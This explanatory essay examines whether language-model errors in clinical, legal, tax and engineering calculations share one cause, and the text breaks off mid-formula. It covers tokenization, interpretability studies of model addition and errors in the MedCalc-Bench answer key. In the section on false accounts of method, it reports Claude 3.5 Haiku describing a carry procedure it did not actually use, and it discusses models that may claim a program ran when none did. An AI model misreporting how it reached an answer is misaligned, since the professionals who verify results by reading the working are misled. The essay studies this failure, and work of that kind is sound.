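# Do language model failures in medical, legal, financial and engineering calculation share a cause?

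## The claim and what would test it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to continue a passage, one fragment at a time. A doctor may ask one to estimate kidney function, a taxpayer to work out one line of a return, a defence lawyer to find an offence level under sentencing guidelines, or an engineer to calculate the load on a beam. Each of these is a *professional calculation*, a task in which a fixed rule of a profession turns the facts of a case into a number, a code or a date. The *rule* may be a formula, a scoring table, a tax table, a statute or a manual. Language models get some of these calculations wrong, and occasionally the answer contains a figure or a source that nobody can trace.

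The strong form of the claim is that language models make things up whenever a profession requires specialised calculation, which would explain all of these failures at once. Nobody in particular seems to have originated it, but similar wording appears in the trade press. A writer for the trade site VKTR says of the patterns a chatbot has learned that "Everything outside those patterns is a confident guess", recommends a spreadsheet or Wolfram Alpha for the calculation itself, and then turns to legal research as the next hazard. Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators and so has a stake in the matter, similarly contrasts chatbots that call a calculator with chatbots that try to guess.

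The weaker claim drops the "whenever" and the "make things up". It is only that failures in different professions have a *shared cause*, meaning one defect whose removal would sharply reduce failures in every profession compared. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) defends a version of this. It notes that finance, industry and science all depend on processing numbers, and attributes the failures to poor "numerical grounding", which covers both a weak link between a written numeral and its value and unfaithful operations on that value. But Ni's measurements suggest that these are two defects. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 all scored higher on representing numbers (comparing them, converting formats) than on carrying out procedures with them, by about 0.19 on numbers of familiar length and 0.27 on longer ones. A large reasoning budget raised Gemini 3's procedural score on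 the longer numbers by 0.287 but its representational score by only 0.093. Since the same remedy improved the two scores so unequally, poor "grounding" is probably several faults rather than one.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, offer a version of the weaker claim at the level of a model's internal units. Using trivia questions, they picked out fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. The same neurons then helped to detect false answers to biomedical questions, and to questions about things that do not exist, such as the maker of an invented medicine. On the invented items a detector for Llama-3.3-70B was right 96.7% of the time, against 69.6% for one built on random neurons. (For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than random.)

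Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, reject the claim. They trained detectors of this kind in six fields, including law and finance, and tested each detector on the other five. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the detectors averaged 0.783 in their own field and 0.563 elsewhere. They conclude that hallucination is "not a single mechanism with a universal neural signature". Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found mixed evidence. Four neurons were common to a trivia set of ten and a biomedical set of eight, but none were common to the biomedical set and a set drawn from web questions. When they switched off the trivia neurons, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for random neurons in the same layers. This is evidence against the idea that these neurons cause the errors, but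 the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so part of the fall could be models declining to answer.

These neuron studies are only indirectly relevant to professional calculation. In Vaddi and Vaddi's comparison, the legal task is to identify the holding of a case, and the financial task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. Neither task has a numerical answer. Vaddi and Vaddi also count a wrong choice from a fixed list as a hallucination, which is a very loose use of the term.

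### From a record to a number

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, one is chosen, and the process repeats. It produces numbers the same way it produces words. Ni points out that common methods of splitting text follow frequency and ignore place value, so 12345 might be a single token while 12346 becomes "123" followed by "46". Training creates internal mechanisms that get many sums right, but they approximate arithmetic, and *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) raises the possibility that models sometimes produce common numbers instead of correct ones. Developers can avoid this problem with *code execution*, in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it to do the arithmetic.

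Answering a calculation question takes four steps, only one of which is arithmetic. Suppose a doctor asks for the kidney function of a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kilograms and whose blood contains 1.0 milligram per decilitre of creatinine, a waste product. The first step, *rule selection*, means choosing or recalling the right rule in the right version. One option is the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for men is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine). *Input extraction* means taking the right values, units and dates from the record, such as this week's creatinine rather than last year's. *Execution* means applying the rule to the inputs: (140 − 60) × 72 ÷ (72 × 1.0) = 80. *Reporting* means giving the result in the form the reader needs, here 80 millilitres per minute.

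People who catalogue errors in quite different fields have arrived at nearly the same categories. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) sorts financial errors into misunderstood problems, wrong formulas, wrongly extracted numbers and bad calculation. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), which concerns school mathematics, uses the categories false premise, false rule, calculator error and format error.

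If the model uses the right formula and the right values for the same patient but writes 88, that is a *miscalculation*, a wrong result reached from real inputs and a real rule. If the chart records no weight, and the model writes "weight 70 kg" as though it did and arrives at 78, that is a *fabrication*, meaning an input, rule, result or source that has no basis in the record or in the world but is stated as if it had one. A calculator would fix the first answer but not the second, because the arithmetic in the second is already correct. Under these definitions, using an outdated but genuine formula is miscalculation, and using an invented coefficient is fabrication. When a model gives a number without working, an outsider often cannot tell which of the two has happened.

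Researchers usually use the term *hallucination* for both invented facts and calculation errors. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates it with an invented Sarah Collins who was the first person to travel to Mars, and with the answer 50 to 5+5×5, which equals 30. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes both invented birthdays and miscounted letters because its theory concerns plausible falsehoods in general. But a hallucination rate based on such a broad definition cannot support the strong claim, because it counts wrong sums as inventions.

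### Five candidate causes

**Inexact internal arithmetic** is the obvious explanation, and in some settings the correct one. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and found that calculation errors were the most common fault in every model. How often a model makes these errors also depends on the context of the calculation. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models did significantly better on sums they had got wrong inside worded answers when the same sums were posed on their own.

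**Poor recall of rare or changing rules** would cause errors before any arithmetic starts. Alansari and Luqman list rare knowledge and outdated knowledge among the sources of hallucination, and professional rules are often both rare and revised. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a test of clinical calculators, gives the example of a kidney equation with a 2009 and a 2021 version. A model may recall one version when the test uses the other.

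**Misread inputs** appear in the same audit, where models took values from the wrong hospital admission. The evidence from finance is mixed. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), which tests models that must locate their evidence visually in documents, misreading the documents is the most common error, and arithmetic accounts for only 5 of 100 sampled errors. In *FinanceReasoning*, formula errors increase with difficulty, while extraction errors stay low at every level. The difference is most likely due to the material the models had to read, so the most common error can vary within one profession depending on how the records are presented.

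**Loss of consistency over long procedures** is harder to isolate, because long tasks usually demand more knowledge too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need for knowledge and planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but even the best of those tested this way, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Planting errors in earlier turns made later errors more likely, though not for Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode could do 2,176 additions in a single turn. This cause may therefore already be weak in strong models on tasks this simple.

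Kalai and colleagues favour **training that rewards guessing** as the explanation. Most tests give no marks for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, covers only "arbitrary" facts whose truth the training data cannot settle, so it does not cover multiplication. Pressure to answer can produce invented figures even without a language model. In *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, Beskorovainyi (2026) describes a program he wrote to check company accounts using only fixed rules. When no rule yielded a second figure, the program returned the reported figure with its sign reversed. He calls that a guess and writes that the program should have abstained.

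The five come apart when somebody changes the task. The table gives what each would predict if it were the only fault at work.

| Candidate cause | Rule supplied | Code execution added | An input is missing | No calculation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexact internal arithmetic | Little change | Errors fall sharply | No special effect | Errors disappear |
| Poor recall of rules | Errors fall sharply | Little change: the program runs the wrong formula correctly | The model may overlook the gap, because the rule it recalls does not call for that input | Errors persist wherever the answer depends on knowing the rule |
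| Misread inputs | Little change | Little change | A real value from the wrong place fills the gap | Errors persist in plain look-up questions |
| Loss of consistency | Errors still grow with the number of steps | Errors fall if one program runs the whole procedure, less if the model directs each step | No special effect in short tasks | Long procedures without numbers fail too |
| Reward for guessing | Errors fall only where the rule was the unknown | Little change | An invented value fills the gap | Invented names, dates and sources persist |

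The first two changes, supplying the rule and adding code, are also possible remedies. The missing-input test would best distinguish fabrication from other failures, but it is easy to leave out. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) acknowledges that MedCode, a system that does medical calculations by writing programs, has not been tested on incomplete or conflicting records and may not extend to formulas absent from its training.

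### Similar failure rates from different faults

If a procedure has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. A twenty-line tax worksheet in which each line has a 95% chance of being correct is therefore entirely correct about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A model that always applies a kidney function formula correctly, but finds the right laboratory value in only 36% of charts, gets the same score. So does a model on a four-step task where each step succeeds 77.5% of the time. Anyone who sees only these three scores will suspect a shared cause, but better arithmetic might improve the worksheet score while doing nothing for the kidney estimate.

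Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to estimate how many steps a model can complete with success rate *s*, which is roughly ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy per step. For a success rate of one half, this gives 14 steps at *p* = 0.95 and 69 at *p* = 0.99. A modest gain in accuracy per step can therefore look as if a defect has been eliminated. The formula assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, and the first two assumptions fail in the running-total experiment. The formula is useful for building intuition, but it poorly predicts how a model will do on a particular tax return.

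Correlated failures are also weak evidence of a shared cause. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025), who work at Omni Calculator, gave five chatbots 500 everyday calculation problems and found that the chatbots often fail on the same problems but differ in the types of error they make. Some problems are harder for all chatbots, and that alone would produce most of the pattern.

Error labels can misidentify the cause of a failure. Beskorovainyi entered a 2026 contest in which systems had to give two values for an item in a company's accounts: the one reported and the one implied by other relationships in the filing. The organisers labelled each failure by the first check it failed, and calculation was the last check. For one of the three accounting rules, the second value was the first with its sign reversed in all 110 published practice cases, so there was no sum to get wrong. Yet at least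 11 of the 12 "calculation errors" of one joint winner, and 12 of the 13 of the other, fell under that rule. If the hidden test cases follow the same pattern, which seems a safe assumption, these systems were picking the wrong figure or the wrong route, and a calculator would not have fixed that.

### Testing a cause by removing it

An intervention can test whether the failures share a cause. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their neurons, because accurate prediction shows only a correlation. An *ablation* removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed. Researchers can study a fault in the same way, by removing the opportunity for it and counting the errors that remain. For professional calculation, the simplest such experiment compares *closed-book* answers, in which the model recalls the rule from training, with *open-book* answers, in which the prompt supplies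 it.

In the clinical audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, open-book prompts nearly eliminated recall errors. The best version still left 198 wrong answers (18.0%), and most of the remaining errors were in extraction and arithmetic precision. In *EngTrace*, supplying the equations helped only gpt-oss-20b, the model with the most conceptual errors, while extra reasoning most helped two models whose mistakes were mainly slips. This is what we would expect if recall and arithmetic are separate faults, but each result comes from only one or two models. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) adds a small example from a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors, which a calculator would not fix, became much more common with four.

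Removing a suspected cause to see whether failures fall can mislead, because a remedy for one step may also help another. A prompt that supplies a formula also shows which inputs to look for, so it may improve extraction as well as recall. Code execution makes the model write down every input, with a similar effect. The size of the improvement also depends on the other steps. Suppose a model recalls the right rule 60% of the time in two professions, and extracts the inputs correctly 95% of the time in one and 60% in the other. Supplying the rule cuts failures from 43% to 5% in the first profession but only from 64% to 40% in the second, even though recall was equally poor in both. A fair comparison therefore needs to test the remedies separately and in combination on the same model.

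Some proposed causes cannot be removed. A language model "only predicts the next word" when its answer is correct as well as when it is wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists, among its explanations of hallucination, a proof that no language model can avoid falsehoods on every possible input. If the proof is right, it applies equally to every profession, so it cannot explain why a model gets one calculation right and another wrong.

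The strong claim is the easiest to refute because it includes the word "whenever". It would be false if, in even one profession, models calculated reliably or made errors mostly without inventing anything. Engineering already comes close. The five best models score near the maximum on the final answers in *EngTrace*, and the experts found mostly slips in the wrong answers they read. A more cautious version is that the need to calculate makes fabrication more likely. That would be false if models fabricated just as often on matched questions from the same profession that need no calculation.

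The weaker claim takes longer to refute because it asserts only that some shared cause exists. The strongest single result against it would be a crossover, in which supplying the rule sharply reduces failures in one profession but barely reduces them in another, while code execution does the reverse for the same model. That would rule out both poor recall and inexact arithmetic as the shared cause. The other three candidates would each need their own test, and even if all five were ruled out, there could be a shared cause that nobody has thought of. The denial that a shared cause exists would be refuted if a remedy aimed at a single fault sharply reduced failures in every profession compared. Replacing an old model with a newer one would not count, however much the results improved, because a new model changes all five candidates at once.

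## How language models do arithmetic

Inexact internal arithmetic is the easiest of the five candidate causes to study on its own, because researchers can give a model calculations that need no professional knowledge. The results depend heavily on how the model reaches its answer. In *bare arithmetic*, it writes the result immediately after the question. In *written-out reasoning*, it first writes intermediate steps, sometimes many thousands of tokens long. With *code execution*, it runs a program to do the calculation. The same model can fail most multiplications in bare arithmetic and get nearly all of them right after long reasoning, so a claim like "GPT-5 can't multiply" is of little use unless it states the conditions.

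### From digits to tokens

Language models process numbers as tokens, and developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPT-5's tokenizer splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, leaving any one or two remaining digits as a shorter group, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Anthropic's token counts for Claude Opus 4.1 fit the same scheme, whereas Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 seem to use one token per digit.

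Splitting numbers into three-digit tokens from the left is awkward for addition, which people do on paper by lining the numbers up on the right. In 1234567 + 89012, the first number becomes 123, 456 and 7 and the second becomes 890 and 12, so no token in one covers the same decimal places as a token in the other. Tokens do line up when both numbers have the same length, but GPT-5 is still more accurate if that length is a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. However, the models with one token per digit made more alignment errors overall, so splitting into threes may also help.

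Arithmetic is also hard for a model because it writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. Changing 4999 + 5000 to 4999 + 5001 changes the answer from 9999 to 10000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digit of the question. A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps therefore has to get every carry right before it writes the first digit.

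### Inside the model

The model turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and groups of neurons transform it. In bare arithmetic, the model has to do all the calculating in these passes, one for each token of the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Internal units that respond to the approximate size of each number activate a unit for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates another for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. A unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 works like an entry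 in an addition table, promoting answers that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number ending in 5 within five of 92.

This process does not resemble adding up columns, and it suggests a characteristic kind of mistake. If the size path gave about 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by exactly ten but look reasonable.

Lindsey and colleagues draw such diagrams from a simplified copy of the model, then check the main links by suppressing or swapping units in the original model. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and 36 + 59 is one of those prompts.

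The unit for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum, such as a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended, and a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount. In a reference list, it helped to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is some of the best evidence for a shared cause, at least for the execution step, because a fault in a mechanism used for both astronomy and accounts could affect both a tax return and a drug dose. But the model uses this mechanism only after it has determined that it should add, and which numbers. Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how it determines this, and they give estimating tax information as one example of the open question.

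Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer a more mathematical account. They propose that the vector for a number *a* is approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

[*a*, cos(2π*a*/T), sin(2π*a*/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The entry *a* grows in a straight line, and each cosine–sine pair marks a position on a circle. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

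Addition then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 sits where 6 does, at six tenths of a turn, and 59 sits at nine tenths. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 95 hundredths of a turn. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and later layers produce the answer from that helix.

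Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by inserting the vector for a number from one sum into another sum and measuring how far the output moved towards the first sum's answer. The real vector moved it by 8.34 units. A vector calculated from the helix formula moved it by 7.21, and one from a standard statistical compression with the same number of dimensions moved it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the compression when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or to divide by 5 and drop the remainder. So the helix appears to explain addition well, but probably leaves out something the model uses for other operations.

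Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module also built on circles. For 6 + 8, the module separately computes the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These remainders determine only the last digit, so other components have to supply the tens.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark but disagree that models use a single algorithm. They think models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule of thumb and the correct answer gets the most support. One neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and makes tokens such as 5 and 005 more likely.

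In all these accounts, models combine several partial results in a way very unlike the schoolbook method. The accounts differ on whether the parts amount to an algorithm, which may partly be because they describe the model at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fit their helices to the activity of individual neurons, and a neuron that responds to a narrow range of results could be part of a clock algorithm. The answer would matter for repairs, because improving a single algorithm should help with every sum, while improving one heuristic should help only with the sums it covers.

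The evidence comes from adding small numbers, in fairly weak models. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also concerns two-digit addition. The strongest models of 2026 could add rather differently, and any model could use a rather different method to multiply long numbers.

### False accounts of the method

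Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the model's work on this longer prompt, they found the same units as before, for rough size and for last digits.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition separately. Its training data contains many explanations by people who carry the 1, and the model learns to produce similar text. Training shapes the internal paths it uses to add because they lead to correct answers, but nothing in training connects those paths to the explanations.

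Under the definitions used here, 95 is a correct result, but the model's account of it is a fabrication because it names a procedure the model did not follow. A test that scores only the final number would miss the fabrication. This matters in professional work because people check a calculation by reading the working. An explanation written after the answer may be a valid derivation that a reader can verify, but it is not evidence of how the model reached the answer. Steps written before the answer are more informative, since the model takes them as input when it produces the rest.

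If a model claimed to have run a program when none ran, that would be a fabrication of the same kind, even if the number was right. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes answered without using the code execution it had, so access to the tool doesn't show that a program ran. A user who needs to know can check the log of executed programs instead of relying on the model's account.

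### How accuracy falls with length

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, with no room for intermediate steps. The best, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, got 25.0%. Accuracy dropped quickly as the numbers grew. Google's Gemma-4-E2B was right 40% of the time when multiplying two two-digit numbers, 2.6% with two three-digit numbers and 0.8% when one of the numbers had four digits.

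The wrong answers were usually close to the correct ones. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1% on average, as one would expect if the model estimates size separately from exact digits. Its wrong tens digits also matched the correct digit in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. This effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Errors like these are miscalculations, with no sign that the model is making up figures. But a reader who checks only whether a tax bill is plausible will miss a 1% error.

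Larger models do much better, though unevenly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) measured models' accuracy at multiplying two four-digit numbers without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. They warn that these figures are not a ranking and may carry selection effects.

Addition is easier but also gets worse with length. Bie and colleagues asked models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write just the answer. The accuracy of every model without code execution fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Two faults explain 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5:

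- In a *misalignment*, the model shifts one number sideways. For 555555 + 123456 it might start writing 5679006, which is 5555550 + 123456, when the sum is 679011.
- In a *close carry error*, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. In miniature, 14 + 15 becomes 39, or 14 + 16 becomes 20.

Errors at close carries are nearly independent, as the formula *pⁿ* assumes, since the first error often occurred about where independent failures would put it. About one column in five produces a close carry, so a 75-digit sum contains about 15 of them, while a seven-digit sum, such as one in a set of accounts, contains only one or two. A model that got 1% of close carries wrong would get the 75-digit sum right 86% of the time and the seven-digit sum nearly 99% of the time. Most professional addition is short enough for this fault to matter little, unless it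 involves many sums in a row.

### Decimals, division and powers

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested a wider range of operations, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, many of them decimals. They told the models not to use tools and ran several of them at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings. They could not verify that the commercial models used no tools, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for two of the models.

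| Operation | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, maximal reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6 | 98.4 | 82.2 | 91.0 |
| Multiplication | 14.2 | 97.8 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| Division | 6.6 | 91.4 | 21.8 | 48.0 |
| Mean of a short list | 33.2 | 73.8 | 55.8 | 67.6 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8 | 34.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
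| Powers and roots | 2.4 | 46.8 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

Written-out reasoning helps because the model can break a product into small pieces, write each piece down and refer back to it. For GPT-5 this nearly closes the gap in multiplication and division, but it used an average of 8,749 tokens for one multiplication and 28,086 for one power or root, compared with 21 when it answered directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 12,000 tokens per multiplication and still got more than half of them wrong. Powers and roots remain difficult for both models. The test includes only whole-number powers and roots, so it doesn't cover logarithms or formulas with an exponent such as 1.2.

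An exact match on 15 digits is a much stricter standard than most professions need. Kreitner and colleagues also report a score that amounts to the share of leading digits a model gets right before its first error. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 30.9% on multiplication, or between four and five correct digits out of 15, and 19.0% on powers and roots, or about three. Doctors usually need only two or three digits of a kidney function estimate, so a model this inexact could often give them a usable answer. A tax of $84,316.27 has to be correct to all seven digits. Failure rates can therefore differ between professions because they tolerate different amounts of error, even when the defect in the model is the same.

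Some steps that look like arithmetic are barely affected. In one test, the model must identify which of several intervals contains a given number, as a person does when finding the right row in a tax table or a scoring table. GPT-5 got 92.4% of these right with minimal reasoning and all of them with maximal reasoning. Llama 4 Maverick, which does not reason at length, got 76.0%. If a strong model still applies the wrong tax bracket after reasoning about a case, it more likely used the wrong table or the wrong income than compared two numbers incorrectly.

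### When a computer does the sum

Bie and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution on the same additions of up to 100 digits. It usually wrote a short Python program, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall significantly as the numbers got longer. It still made some errors, including cases where it had not run a program and others where it had run one but copied the answer wrongly.

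The language model has to copy the program's output into its answer token by token. Developers could avoid this by inserting the result directly. Getting the model to use the program every time is harder, because somebody has to decide which parts of the text contain a calculation. These include the total at the foot of a table and phrases such as "roughly a third of her income".

Kreitner and colleagues also object that a model using tools must identify and construct every operation correctly before the computer can carry it out. They regard both tools and long reasoning as crutches, and would prefer models that calculate well internally. They propose representing each number as a single token that contains its binary form, and small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. For someone completing a tax return, though, either crutch is good enough if it gets the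 multiplication right. The objection about constructing the operations matters more, because better internal arithmetic would not solve that problem.

### Advanced mathematics and simple sums

All this can seem inconsistent with how much models have improved at mathematics. Bie and colleagues mention medals at international competitions. Bolton and colleagues add solved conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős and a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That month, the research institute Epoch AI declared that models had saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

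FrontierMath is good evidence that the best models can follow long and difficult arguments, but poor evidence that they can multiply two seven-digit numbers without help. People become good at arithmetic long before they can do research mathematics, but models have no such order. A proof may contain hardly any long multiplication, and a model working on one can write out its reasoning at length. If the model may also run code, its score does not measure its unaided arithmetic.

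These results weaken the popular explanation that models get professional calculations wrong because they are bad at maths. The maths in a tax worksheet is far simpler than the maths in a FrontierMath problem, so when one of the newest models fails on the worksheet despite having time to reason and a calculator, lack of mathematical ability is an unlikely cause. It remains a reasonable explanation for errors by older models, or by models that answer quickly without a calculator.

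### What inexact arithmetic can still explain

When a model has a calculator, inexact arithmetic can explain an error only if the model did not use the calculator or miscopied the result. This may still happen often in ordinary use. A chatbot that mentions a percentage in passing, or fills in a total as it writes a table, is working without a calculator even if it has one, and many of its wrong answers will be plausible in size.

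A calculator can also make an invented input look more reliable. In the earlier kidney example, a program given the invented weight of 70 kilograms would return 77.78 millilitres per minute, and the two decimal places wrongly suggest that the weight was carefully measured.

Professions also differ in how much difficult arithmetic they require. An offence level under sentencing guidelines is a sum of small whole numbers, and even Llama3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, could add numbers below 100 with 98% accuracy. Financial ratios need division, some clinical formulas need powers, and taxes need exact products. If inexact arithmetic were the main fault, errors would be common in those calculations and rare in offence levels, and code execution would remove most of the errors. If a strong model often gets offence levels wrong, the cause must be something other than addition, most likely that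 it applies the wrong rule or takes the wrong facts from the case.

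## Clinical calculators

Doctors usually estimate kidney function or stroke risk by entering the patient's values into a *clinical calculator*, a web page or app that applies a published rule. A language model can attempt the same calculation directly from the patient's notes, and researchers have tested this in enough detail to show which step fails.

Most of the evidence comes from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that Khandekar, Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each case has a patient note, usually several paragraphs long, and a question that calls for one of 55 calculators. Some calculators are equations, for which an answer must be within 5% of the reference answer. Others are scores that add up points for findings such as diabetes or a previous stroke, and the total must match exactly. The original test set had 1,047 cases. A corrected release, MedCalc-Bench Verified, has 1,100, with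 20 for each calculator.

### One patient, two equations

The CKD-EPI equations estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. They differ from the Cockcroft–Gault formula in the earlier example, and they exist in a 2009 and a 2021 version. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 milligrams per decilitre, the 2021 version reduces to

142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

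For a 60-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.4, this is 142 × 0.4353 × 0.6886 × 1.012, or about 43.1. The 2009 version has slightly different constants:

141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018

The 2009 equation gives 40.7. A 5% tolerance around 43.1 runs from 40.9 to 45.2, so a model that recalls the 2009 equation and calculates perfectly fails if it reports 40.7 but passes if it rounds to 41. Both values fall in the same stage of chronic kidney disease (30 to 44), so the choice of version would probably not change this woman's treatment. It could if her notes describe her as Black, because the 2009 equation then multiplies the result by 1.159, which gives 47.2 and moves her into a milder stage. The 2021 version does not use race.

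Small arithmetic errors matter less here. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* gives the example of GLM-4.7, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which calculated 0.9938^53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This 0.7% error would leave the estimate well within the tolerance unless other errors added to it. A wrong constant causes a much larger error. The divisor for men is 0.9, and using 0.7 instead underestimates kidney function by 26% for every man with a creatinine above 0.9.

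### Errors in the answer key

That last mistake was in the benchmark's own software. The audit found more than 20 errors in the programs that compute the reference answers, including the use of 0.7 as the divisor for men. In one score, a misspelt variable name, "liver_diease", gave every patient with liver disease zero points for the condition. The factor for converting a fentanyl patch into an equivalent dose of morphine was 0.13 instead of 2.4, about 18 times too small. These errors were in conventional programs, so replacing a language model with code doesn't by itself make a clinical calculation safe.

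Language models introduced other errors into the answer key. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's developers used GPT-3.5 to match notes to calculators, GPT-4 to extract the findings, and scripts to calculate the results. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer five times with web search and code, and accepted a result only if at least four runs agreed. They conclude that at least 27% of the original test answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note.

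Three physicians among the authors then worked out 50 of the disputed cases themselves, mostly without seeing either answer. Their results matched the recomputed answers in 74% of cases and the original answers in 20%. These were the cases where the two sets of answers disagreed most, so 20% is a poor estimate of the original answers' accuracy across the whole benchmark. But the errors are common enough to distort comparisons. Ye and colleagues estimate that the original answers understate the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

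The answer key for MedCalc-Bench contains errors, so any failure rate measured on the benchmark counts some correct answers as failures. Differences between two conditions on the same cases are more reliable, since most errors in the key affect both conditions.

### Grading each step

In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty cases from the original test set and used DeepSeek's chat model to grade answers to the remaining 940 on four steps: the formula (rule selection), the values taken from the note (input extraction), the calculation (execution) and the final answer. On a sample of 46 answers, the model agreed with medical experts on the formula 90.2% of the time and on the extracted values 78.3% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 84.8% of the time on each.

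Write V(S) for "step S is correct", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". With F, E, C and A for the four steps, a case counts as correct only if all of them are:

κ = V(F) ∧ V(E) ∧ V(C) ∧ V(A)

The *conditional correctness* of a step is the probability that it is correct when every earlier step was:

CCᵢ = P( V(Sᵢ) | V(S₁) ∧ … ∧ V(Sᵢ₋₁) )

The *first-error attribution rate* is the share of failed cases in which that step was the first to go wrong:

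FEᵢ = P( V(S₁) ∧ … ∧ V(Sᵢ₋₁) ∧ ¬V(Sᵢ) | ¬κ )

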